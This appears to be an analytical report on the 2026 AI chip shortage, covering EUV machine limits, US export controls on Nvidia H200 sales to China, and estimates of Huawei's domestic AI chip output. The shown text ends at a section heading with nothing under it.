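The supply of chips in 2026 depends heavily on how much chipmakers invested in 2023 and 2024. Spending on AI was already rising fast, yet TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in each of those years than in 2022. They had just been through a damaging cycle of shortage and oversupply. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies expected a recession and canceled their orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. When demand returned, carmakers couldn't get chips,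 which cost their industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Many buyers then ordered twice what they needed to be sure of getting enough, and chipmakers that expanded to meet these orders ended up with far too much capacity.

Memory makers suffered most, and by 2023 they were losing money and cutting investment just as demand for AI memory was starting to rise quickly. The industry has repeated this cycle for decades. High prices encourage every company to build fabs, the fabs open years later at about the same time, and prices collapse. Some companies then fail, the survivors stop investing, and another shortage begins.

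Fear of another glut still affects how much chipmakers build and whom they supply. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about AI demand, and CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for dependable customers such as Apple even when AI companies would pay more. Patel says TSMC would also rather make Amazon's general-purpose processors than Amazon's AI chips, because demand for the processors grows more steadily. To avoid relying on customers' promises, TSMC now checks cloud companies' finances and power supplies itself and has sent teams to inspect data center projects in the United States.

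### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Several forecasts from early 2026 already look too optimistic about when the shortage will end. In April, Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. In October, TSMC said supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even though it had raised its 2026 capital spending plan from January's figure of about $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It also raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% but left that spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

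TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to 张's account of the October call, *台积电法说会*. It has brought forward the start of production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. It is also considering sites in Texas and discussing a partnership with Elon Musk's planned fab project, Terafab, but only if TSMC runs the factory. Analysts expect TSMC to spend even more in 2027. Their average forecast is $75 billion, and UBS forecasts $90 billion. Because fabs take so long to build, much of that money will produce no chips until 2029 or later. Customers have already booked all of TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028, according to CNAS.

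Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could continue until 2030. Memory makers have an interest in predicting long shortages, because such predictions help them charge high prices and sign long contracts. But customers have offered to finance new production lines, which suggests that they expect a long shortage too.

ASML now expects that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 won't fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some chipmakers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. In September ASML began building a second major campus in Eindhoven.

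The evidence so far for Epoch's forecast of a slowdown is mixed. Epoch argued that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, and that investors would wait to see returns at each stage. A trillion-dollar AI cluster would then arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as past growth implied. Growth hasn't clearly slowed since 2024, but the 2026 shortage came about largely as Epoch's argument would predict, when AI companies reached a scale where more compute required new fabs.

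### How many EUV machines does a gigawatt need?

Patel expects ASML's EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chip supply by 2028 or 2029. Patel starts from the number of wafers needed to fill a gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which is about 55,000 on the 3 nm process, 6,000 on the 5 nm process and 170,000 for memory.

Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, so the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. Almost all of the additional 0.9 million passes must be for memory, since the 6,000 other non-memory wafers would need only 120,000 at 20 passes each. EUV capacity therefore limits both logic and memory production, and a memory maker that buys more machines may leave fewer for TSMC.

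One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines for every gigawatt of AI chips made in a year. The machines cost about $1.2 billion in total, compared with roughly $50 billion for the finished gigawatt, and can keep making chips for many more years.

ASML can make about 70 EUV machines a year, and Patel expected 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 by 2030. With the 250 to 300 already in use, chipmakers would have about 700 machines by the end of the decade. If they used all of them for AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year, at 3.5 machines per gigawatt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the machines.

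Even 200 gigawatts would not sustain the current growth rate. Patel puts new AI data center capacity in the United States at about 20 gigawatts in 2026, so using every EUV machine for AI would allow a tenfold increase in four years. At the current rate of 2.5 times a year, compute would grow 39-fold over the same period. Chips would have to deliver about four times as much compute per watt by 2030 to make up the difference. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's B200 delivers only about 1.5 times as much per watt as the H100, which came out two years earlier. Growth will therefore probably slow before 2030, unless chip designs improve much faster or EUV machines become much more productive.

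Patel's forecast for ASML already looks too low. By October 2026, the company was planning to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If those percentages apply to EUV machines, output would reach about 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. If output then stayed at 118 a year, chipmakers would have about 790 machines in 2030 instead of 700. That is an increase of only 13%, because ASML will have built most of the machines in use in 2030 earlier.

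Faster machines could also raise the limit. Patel's calculation leaves out improvements in speed, although ASML has more than doubled the capabilities of its machines since the first models. Making more machines is harder because ASML depends on specialized suppliers that also need time to expand, such as the German company Zeiss, which supplies its optics.

### What if demand falls?

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If spending stays above that level, the companies will have to use savings or raise money from investors, and the buildout will depend more on investors' confidence. Investors were already worried that October, when Asian chip shares fell sharply amid calls to slow AI development, doubts about returns, and fears of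 higher interest rates.

If demand for AI chips fell, production would fall long before the world's total AI compute did, because the chips last for several years. Chips sold in the year to mid-2026 made up about 62% of the total stock of AI chips, so if sales halved the following year, the stock would still grow by about 31%. Sales might not fall that quickly, because companies such as Nvidia have placed orders with TSMC that they cannot cancel.

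However, chips would become cheaper and probably spread to more owners. Cloud companies with unused chips would cut their rental prices, and those with heavy debts might have to sell hardware. TSMC could sell wafers to phone and PC makers again, but packaging and HBM lines have few other customers. If a government had relied on scarcity to limit who could train large models, many more buyers would now be able to afford to train them, even though fabs were making fewer chips.

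A bust would take longer to affect future supply. Chipmakers would probably finish fabs that were nearly complete and postpone the rest, so fewer chips would be available several years later. New entrants would be at particular risk. Rapidus has no established business to support it during a slump, and Samsung's Texas fab relies mainly on one customer, Tesla. A bust could therefore reduce the number of companies able to make the next generation of chips, even as more existing chips spread to more owners.

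## Do export controls lose force when chips are plentiful?

CNAS argued that the chip shortage of 2026 gave the US government more leverage over foreign buyers and more reason to use it. Some of this argument will no longer apply when supply catches up with demand, and how much depends on what the controls are meant to achieve.

### The scarcity argument

Making one of Nvidia's older H200s takes wafer capacity, high-bandwidth memory and packaging that could have gone into a newer chip. In 2026 suppliers had already sold nearly all of that capacity, so nobody could fill a Chinese order just by producing more. If American companies would have bought whatever China didn't, each additional H200 made for China left those companies with less compute.

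The claim about leverage also requires that a buyer Washington turns away can't get an equally good chip elsewhere, and that the seller loses little by refusing because another customer is waiting. CNAS doesn't explicitly state the point about the seller, but a company with a long queue of customers has less reason to lobby against export controls.

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), sets three conditions under which selling newly made chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers: the Chinese and American orders need a common input, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone to American customers. IFP judged it highly likely that new H200s met all three in 2026. About 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and TSMC's 4 nm and 3 nm processes share 85–90% of their tools.

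IFP estimates that the United States would lose more compute than China gained. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM, and Nvidia's newer B200 contains eight of the same type. If HBM is the limiting input, the memory for 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.27 times the processing performance of an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 units of compute for every unit China receives (0.75 × 2.27). This is a maximum, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase output at all.

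IFP found only weak evidence that exporting H200s already in stock would hurt American buyers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 of them in late 2025. Its sales of H100s and H200s, excluding China, had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to newer chips. An American company might still have wanted H200s at the $27,000 price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, since online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. But large customers negotiate private discounts, so only Nvidia's order books could show whether American buyers wanted the chips at that price.

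Nvidia's behavior in March 2026 supports the argument about new chips. While H200 sales to China were stalled, the company moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its newest chips, the Vera Rubin series, for which OpenAI, Google and others had placed firm orders. By then it had made about 250,000 new H200s for China, which probably left fewer chips for American customers. But the shift may have been brief, because later that month Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said H200 production was restarting.

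### What the H200 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) permits these sales. Before January 2026, the bureau, which runs export controls for the US Department of Commerce, presumed it would refuse a license to sell such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips that fall below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the B200 is too powerful.

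An exporter must certify that its sales of a chip to China total no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States, measured in processing performance. It must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Other conditions cover military users and remote access, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government can collect a 25% import duty. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that President Trump imposed this duty in parallel with the export rules.

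IFP estimated that the cap would allow about 787,500 H200s. It assumed that Nvidia had sold roughly 2.1 million worldwide, three-quarters of them to the United States, and halved the US figure. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) put the limit as high as two million, but IFP thought it unlikely to exceed one million, even including AMD's comparable chip. One million chips would still give Chinese AI developers about four times as much compute as China could manufacture in 2026.

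If chips became plentiful, most of the rule's limits would loosen without any change to the rule, though the performance limits would stay the same. Exporters could truthfully certify that no American customer was waiting and that TSMC had spare capacity. The cap on how many chips China can buy would also rise, because it is a share of American purchases. It will hardly rise for the H200, which few Americans still buy, but if Washington used the same formula for newer chips, every American order would increase the number China could buy.

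The certification didn't restrain sales much during the shortage either. CNAS doubted that any company could credibly promise not to divert capacity when all AI chips draw on the same supply. The bureau granted licenses anyway. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Scarcity gave American officials more reason to withhold chips, but restricting sales still depended on their willingness to do it.

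### What happened to the sales

At first, Beijing limited the sales more than Washington did. Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, but they needed Beijing's permission to import them. In July, Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

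Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in one quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, or 11% of IFP's estimate of the cap. Nvidia could have supplied all of them from the stock it held at the start of the year. The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter.

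Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on November 17 that the company would no longer ship these chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The rule itself still appears to be in force in December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of export restrictions issued in November, lists no change to it.

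Kress said the backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for the lost sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter included none from AI chips for Chinese data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This fits the premise that a seller loses little revenue by refusing a customer during a shortage. But the shortage may not explain Nvidia's decision to halt the sales. Huang, who had defended sales to China for years, had stepped down the week before, and Washington had just tightened other export rules.

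### What remains when supply meets demand?

In October, TSMC said that chip supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, revising its April forecast that supply would catch up with demand in 2027. American and Chinese buyers will therefore probably compete for the same capacity for at least another year. When that competition ends, selling chips to China will no longer leave fewer for American companies, but it will still give China more chips.

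Suppose the United States holds 90 units of compute and China holds 10, a ratio of 9 to 1, and Nvidia exports one more unit to China. In a shortage, by IFP's estimate, the American total falls by 1.7 units, and the ratio becomes 88.3 to 11, or about 8.0 to 1. When chips are plentiful, the United States loses nothing, and the ratio becomes 90 to 11, or about 8.2 to 1. The sale still does more than four-fifths as much damage to the American lead, because most of the damage comes from China's gain. One more unit increases China's compute by 10%, while losing 1.7 units reduces the American total by less than 2%. The case for blocking the sale to protect the American lead is therefore almost as strong after the shortage ends.

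Part of the leverage lasts after a shortage ends. Washington's help in getting chips ahead of others is worth little to a friendly country once anyone can get them promptly, but buyers still need an export license as long as every good supplier is within American legal reach. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) compares large chip allocations to agreements on military bases or nuclear cooperation. When Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, the discussions covered where the chips would be, who would operate them, and what obligations would come with access. American officials could set similar terms in a glut, provided the Emirates had no comparable supplier elsewhere.

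A ban may even deprive its target of more compute when chips are plentiful. Without a ban, a Chinese company in 2026 would still have had to wait behind other customers, but in a glut it could buy as many chips as it could afford. The seller also loses more revenue in a glut, because no other customer takes the chips that China would have bought. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the restrictions of November 2026 could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10–14% of the company's current annual rate. Nvidia can hope to replace that revenue only while other customers are waiting for chips.

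A plentiful supply of chips would probably weaken export controls mainly through politics. Chipmakers with unsold stock would press harder for permission to export, and officials could no longer refuse on the grounds that American companies needed the chips. This may have already happened with Nvidia's H200. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China when the company had hundreds of thousands in stock and few American buyers for them.

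### Relative and absolute advantage

If the two countries' holdings of 90 and 10 units both grow fivefold, to 450 and 50, the ratio is still 9 to 1. But the smaller country now has enough for a project that needs 40 units, which it couldn't have attempted before.

At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the smaller country would get from 10 units to 40 in about 18 months. If export controls had halved its initial stock to five units, the ratio would have been 18 to 1, but the country would have reached 40 units only nine months later. Slowing its growth to a factor of 1.5 a year would cause a longer delay, because getting from 10 units to 40 would then take almost three and a half years. For an absolute goal, limiting how fast a country can add compute is therefore more useful than removing some of what it has.

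Commercial competition depends mostly on the ratio of one side's chips to the other's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how a lead can compound because more chips make for better AI products, which earn more revenue to spend on research. A military contest between two countries with similar technology also depends on the ratio, because each side's AI systems have to outperform the other's.

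Stopping anyone from training a model that could help build a biological weapon depends on the absolute amount of compute they can get. So does enforcing a pause on large training runs, because a secret run needs the same number of chips however many the inspectors' own countries have. The compute a state needs to monitor its own population depends on how many people it watches, and more American data centers don't raise that amount. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that large quantities of older chips could serve military systems, intelligence analysis and industrial robots.

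American export policy has mostly pursued relative goals, which set no fixed limit on how much compute China may have. Before 2022, officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration then aimed for "as large of a lead as possible", in the words of its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The stated purpose of the H200 rule's conditions is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply in a way that harms national security.

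Phillips-Robins and Tan would have policy target the ratio of American to Chinese compute. They estimate the American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest keeping it at about 8 or 9 to 1. They consider the H200 rule's ratio of 2 to 1 too generous. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow exports only while the United States has at least ten times as much AI compute as China. A ratio rule lets China have more compute as American supply grows. Under Moolenaar's rule, if American compute grew from 100 units to 250, China's could grow from 10 to 25.

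A ratio is also hard to measure. Moolenaar's threshold falls inside the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan give for the current advantage, so officials couldn't be sure whether his rule would permit sales today. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

### Does selling chips keep buyers dependent?

According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang persuaded Trump to drop an earlier ban on sales to China by arguing that it serves American interests better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to have none. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) similarly argued that blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, would speed up China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry and weaken American companies. It noted that Nvidia had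 already reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restrictions.

This strategy needs plentiful chips. A developer that receives a small batch, with no assurance of another, has little reason to build its software around them. In a shortage, the exporter also has to divert chips from domestic customers to make foreign ones dependent. If the dependence argument is right, it should become more persuasive as production grows.

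However, the buyer has to accept dependence, and China largely refused to in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. CNAS adds that Beijing is already spending billions on domestic production and that chips alone don't create lasting lock-in. New sales wouldn't reverse Beijing's reluctance to rely on Nvidia, even if years of American bans caused it, as a supporter of exports could argue.

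Even a dependent buyer keeps the chips it already has. If Washington stopped sales while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a country that had been keeping pace would have 40% (1/2.5) of the compute it needed to keep up after one year, and 16% after two. This penalty is severe but would come too slowly to help Washington much in a crisis lasting a few weeks.

As a compromise, Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest that the United States cap the number of chips sold to China and allow only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercially relevant quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers better chips than they could buy at home. The H200 would not qualify because it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip when they wrote.

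### Bargaining chips and AI services

Chatham House argues that chips are a poor bargaining tool because they are not a permanent chokepoint, since smugglers evade the controls and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose highly competitive model was priced far below those of its American rivals. But DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before Washington tightened its rules in 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. These cases support Chatham House's point about enforcement, but they also suggest that Chinese developers still badly want American chips.

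Chatham House's criticism of Washington's inconsistency is stronger. The Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. The Trump administration abandoned it in May and later relaxed the rules on the H200, while members of Congress pushed to tighten them. A buyer has little reason to make concessions for chips if the next policy change might cut off the supply. The H200 also gave Washington little leverage because Beijing turned down most of the deliveries.

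Another objection is that access to AI services matters more than where chips are made or who owns them. If the provider allows it, a Chinese manufacturer can automate a factory with an American model running in another country and gain most of the economic benefit without owning a chip. A developer that wants to train its own model can rent chips abroad. Controls that cover only chip shipments don't prevent either, and more activity will fall outside them as plentiful chips make renting cheaper.

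In November 2026, the United States extended its export controls to rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing limits through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies based in China with more compute than the equivalent of about 760 H200s. That threshold is far below the 10,000 chips at the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a license or face possible restrictions on future chips.

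Chatham House would add limits on the compute available for training, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what users may ask models to do and at what scale. These controls would make evasion harder, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once, which a chipmaker cannot do after a sale. They would give Washington the most influence over ordinary businesses, but a government planning a secret or military project would probably want its own chips, because a foreign provider could watch the work or stop it.

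## How much can China make for itself?

A new TSMC fab leaves the chokepoints in place because it still depends on Dutch and American machines. China could avoid those chokepoints by running its fabs on Chinese machines. If such a second supply chain made good chips in large numbers, the United States and its allies would lose more leverage than if TSMC doubled its output.

China doesn't have such a supply chain yet. According to Patel, all of its 7 nm and 14 nm production relies on ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. Many Chinese AI chips also contain foreign dies or memory.

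### Huawei's output

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of the logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is starting to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Huawei's total is four times what American officials had expected, perhaps partly because it built many of the chips from stockpiled foreign parts. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but has since released a newer chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia.

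Huawei is further behind Nvidia in computing power than in number of chips. An Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's equal 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

Epoch built its estimate from the memory that Huawei could get:

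- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a cheaper, slower memory similar to the kind in phones
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, using HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

The smuggling figures are speculative. Epoch inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

With only Chinese memory of either kind, Huawei could have made about 990,000 chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of roughly 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output. But three-quarters of them would have been 950PRs, which have less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, a stage of inference that needs less bandwidth than writing the answer.

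Epoch's longer forecasts count only chips with HBM, because Huawei's roadmap through 2029 shows no further chips with the slower memory.

| Year and memory supply | Huawei, H100-equivalents | Nvidia, H100-equivalents | Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 23 million | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 23 million | about 0.5% |
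| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 11% |
| 2030, optimistic Chinese HBM supply | 12–18 million | nearly 100 million (2028 level) | 12–18% |

Epoch considers smuggling on the scale shown in the table implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 scenario assumes China increases HBM wafer production 18-fold in four years, and it compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's from two years earlier.

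Huawei gains so little on Nvidia by 2028 because Nvidia's chips are improving too. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the total compute gap is almost 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times.

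Huawei has since announced, at its annual conference in September, that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, and acknowledged that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Under the new roadmap, Huawei promises a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute part of that to chips designed for less precise arithmetic, which gets more operations from the same silicon. They still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

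A 4% share leaves the American lead intact, but China's 880,000 H100-equivalents a year is almost nine times the high end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. China already makes so many chips that an international limit on training couldn't work without its cooperation.

### Memory, yield and lithography

HBM is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production in 2026. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American restrictions on HBM took effect, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. CXMT is trying to replace it with HBM of its own. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch uses, estimates that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Huawei will have to share that supply with Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers.

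According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production capacity. Those 160,000 chips are half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Forecasters disagree about how far behind CXMT is. *Escape Velocity*, from the technology consultancy Futurum, puts the gap at one product cycle and forecasts that CXMT will ship equivalents of SK Hynix's 2024 memory in 2026 and move to the next generation, HBM4, in 2027. Epoch puts the gap at two generations. Huawei's plans fit Epoch's estimate better, because the bandwidth it expects from the Ascend 970 implies memory that still falls short of HBM4 at the end of 2028.

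Logic dies are less of a constraint, although SMIC wastes many of them. A single defect can ruin a die, so the share that works falls exponentially with the die's area:

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

As an example, Epoch assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, compared with about 18% of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% of the 400 mm² dies in the 950. The higher yield probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies for the newer chip. SMIC's actual yields may differ, because the 70% is an assumption and designers can often make a faulty die usable by switching off the damaged part.

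Even at these yields, Huawei doesn't need many wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm², of which about 50 would work. Each Ascend 950 contains two of these dies, so the 1.07 million made in 2026 would take about 43,000 wafers, not counting any losses in packaging. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The year's 950s would use about one month of SMIC's capacity, though phone chips and other AI chips need some of it too.

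Huawei is also building its own fabs. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, relayed a 2025 Financial Times report that three were under construction and that their combined output would exceed what SMIC was then producing on comparable lines.

The lack of EUV machines limits the quality of Chinese chips more than the quantity. The wavelength of DUV light is too long to print the finest layers in one pass, so SMIC prints each of them in several exposures. This method, called multipatterning, slows production and makes defects more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030.

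Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It will start with phone chips, because they are small and run cool. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of the two-die stacks made from them will have two good dies, compared with about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic dies in 2028, using a much denser process.

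### The Horinger data center

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a rough check on how many Ascend chips are in use. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch's researchers studied it with commercial satellite images.

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. The researchers counted the cooling units on the roofs, identified their types and sizes, and estimated how much heat they could remove, and therefore roughly how much power the computers inside could draw. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it has so few cooling towers that it is unlikely to house powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling and room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

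They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", which are blurs that appear when something moves while the satellite is recording. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth was complete but not yet operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the three running buildings at 170 megawatts.

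Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so the researchers assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated that Horinger holds 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent in compute to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

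The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Some of this uncertainty comes from the power estimate, and some comes from the assumption about which chips Huawei installed. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another large data center in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, also from Ascend 910Cs, and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Horinger should reach only 141,000 in early 2028, when a building for Ascend 950s opens, so a Chinese site could grow much faster than the Horinger comparison suggests.

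The study also measures what Huawei has installed, which is more than China could have made alone. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The newer Ascend 950s will be a better test of domestic production.

Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are already enough to matter for a limit on training. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, they would perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Huawei's software may not allow that yet. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek plans to use its new Ascends only for inference.

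### How equipment controls work, and where they leak

The lack of a single kind of machine can hold back a whole fab, so governments can restrict only the few chipmaking machines that are hardest to replace. The clearest case is the Dutch refusal to license sales of EUV machines to China. Huawei has capable designers and SMIC has factory space, but neither can get past the 5 nm class this decade without EUV.

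China can get around the controls in several ways. SMIC can still use older machines, and Patel says China can import a large amount of DUV equipment from ASML. With enough multipatterning, those machines can produce chips that the allies had hoped to stop China from making.

Export controls also differ among allies. The machines that etch vertical connections through chips for stacking come from the American company Lam Research and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Epoch lists Lam's as export-controlled and Tokyo Electron's as uncontrolled. When two countries supply the same tool and only one restricts it, the restriction mainly shifts sales to the other.

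Export controls don't cover some important tools. Chinese companies can freely buy most of the equipment for joining two layers of logic, including the machines that align and bond the dies. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonder, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Controls do cover the deposition tools that fill the vertical connections with copper, and those tools matter more when Huawei tries to stack three or more layers.

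Buyers can also import chips instead of the machines that make them. In 2024 Huawei used a shell company to buy roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC. SemiAnalysis calls the resulting stock a "die bank" and thinks Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without it. The US government now presumes that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

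Export controls are also weaker when a government takes months to agree on them, because the target can stock up in the meantime. Chinese companies bought enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for one to two million Ascend chips before the controls began. Unlike a machine, though, a stockpile of parts eventually runs out.

### China's own lithography machines

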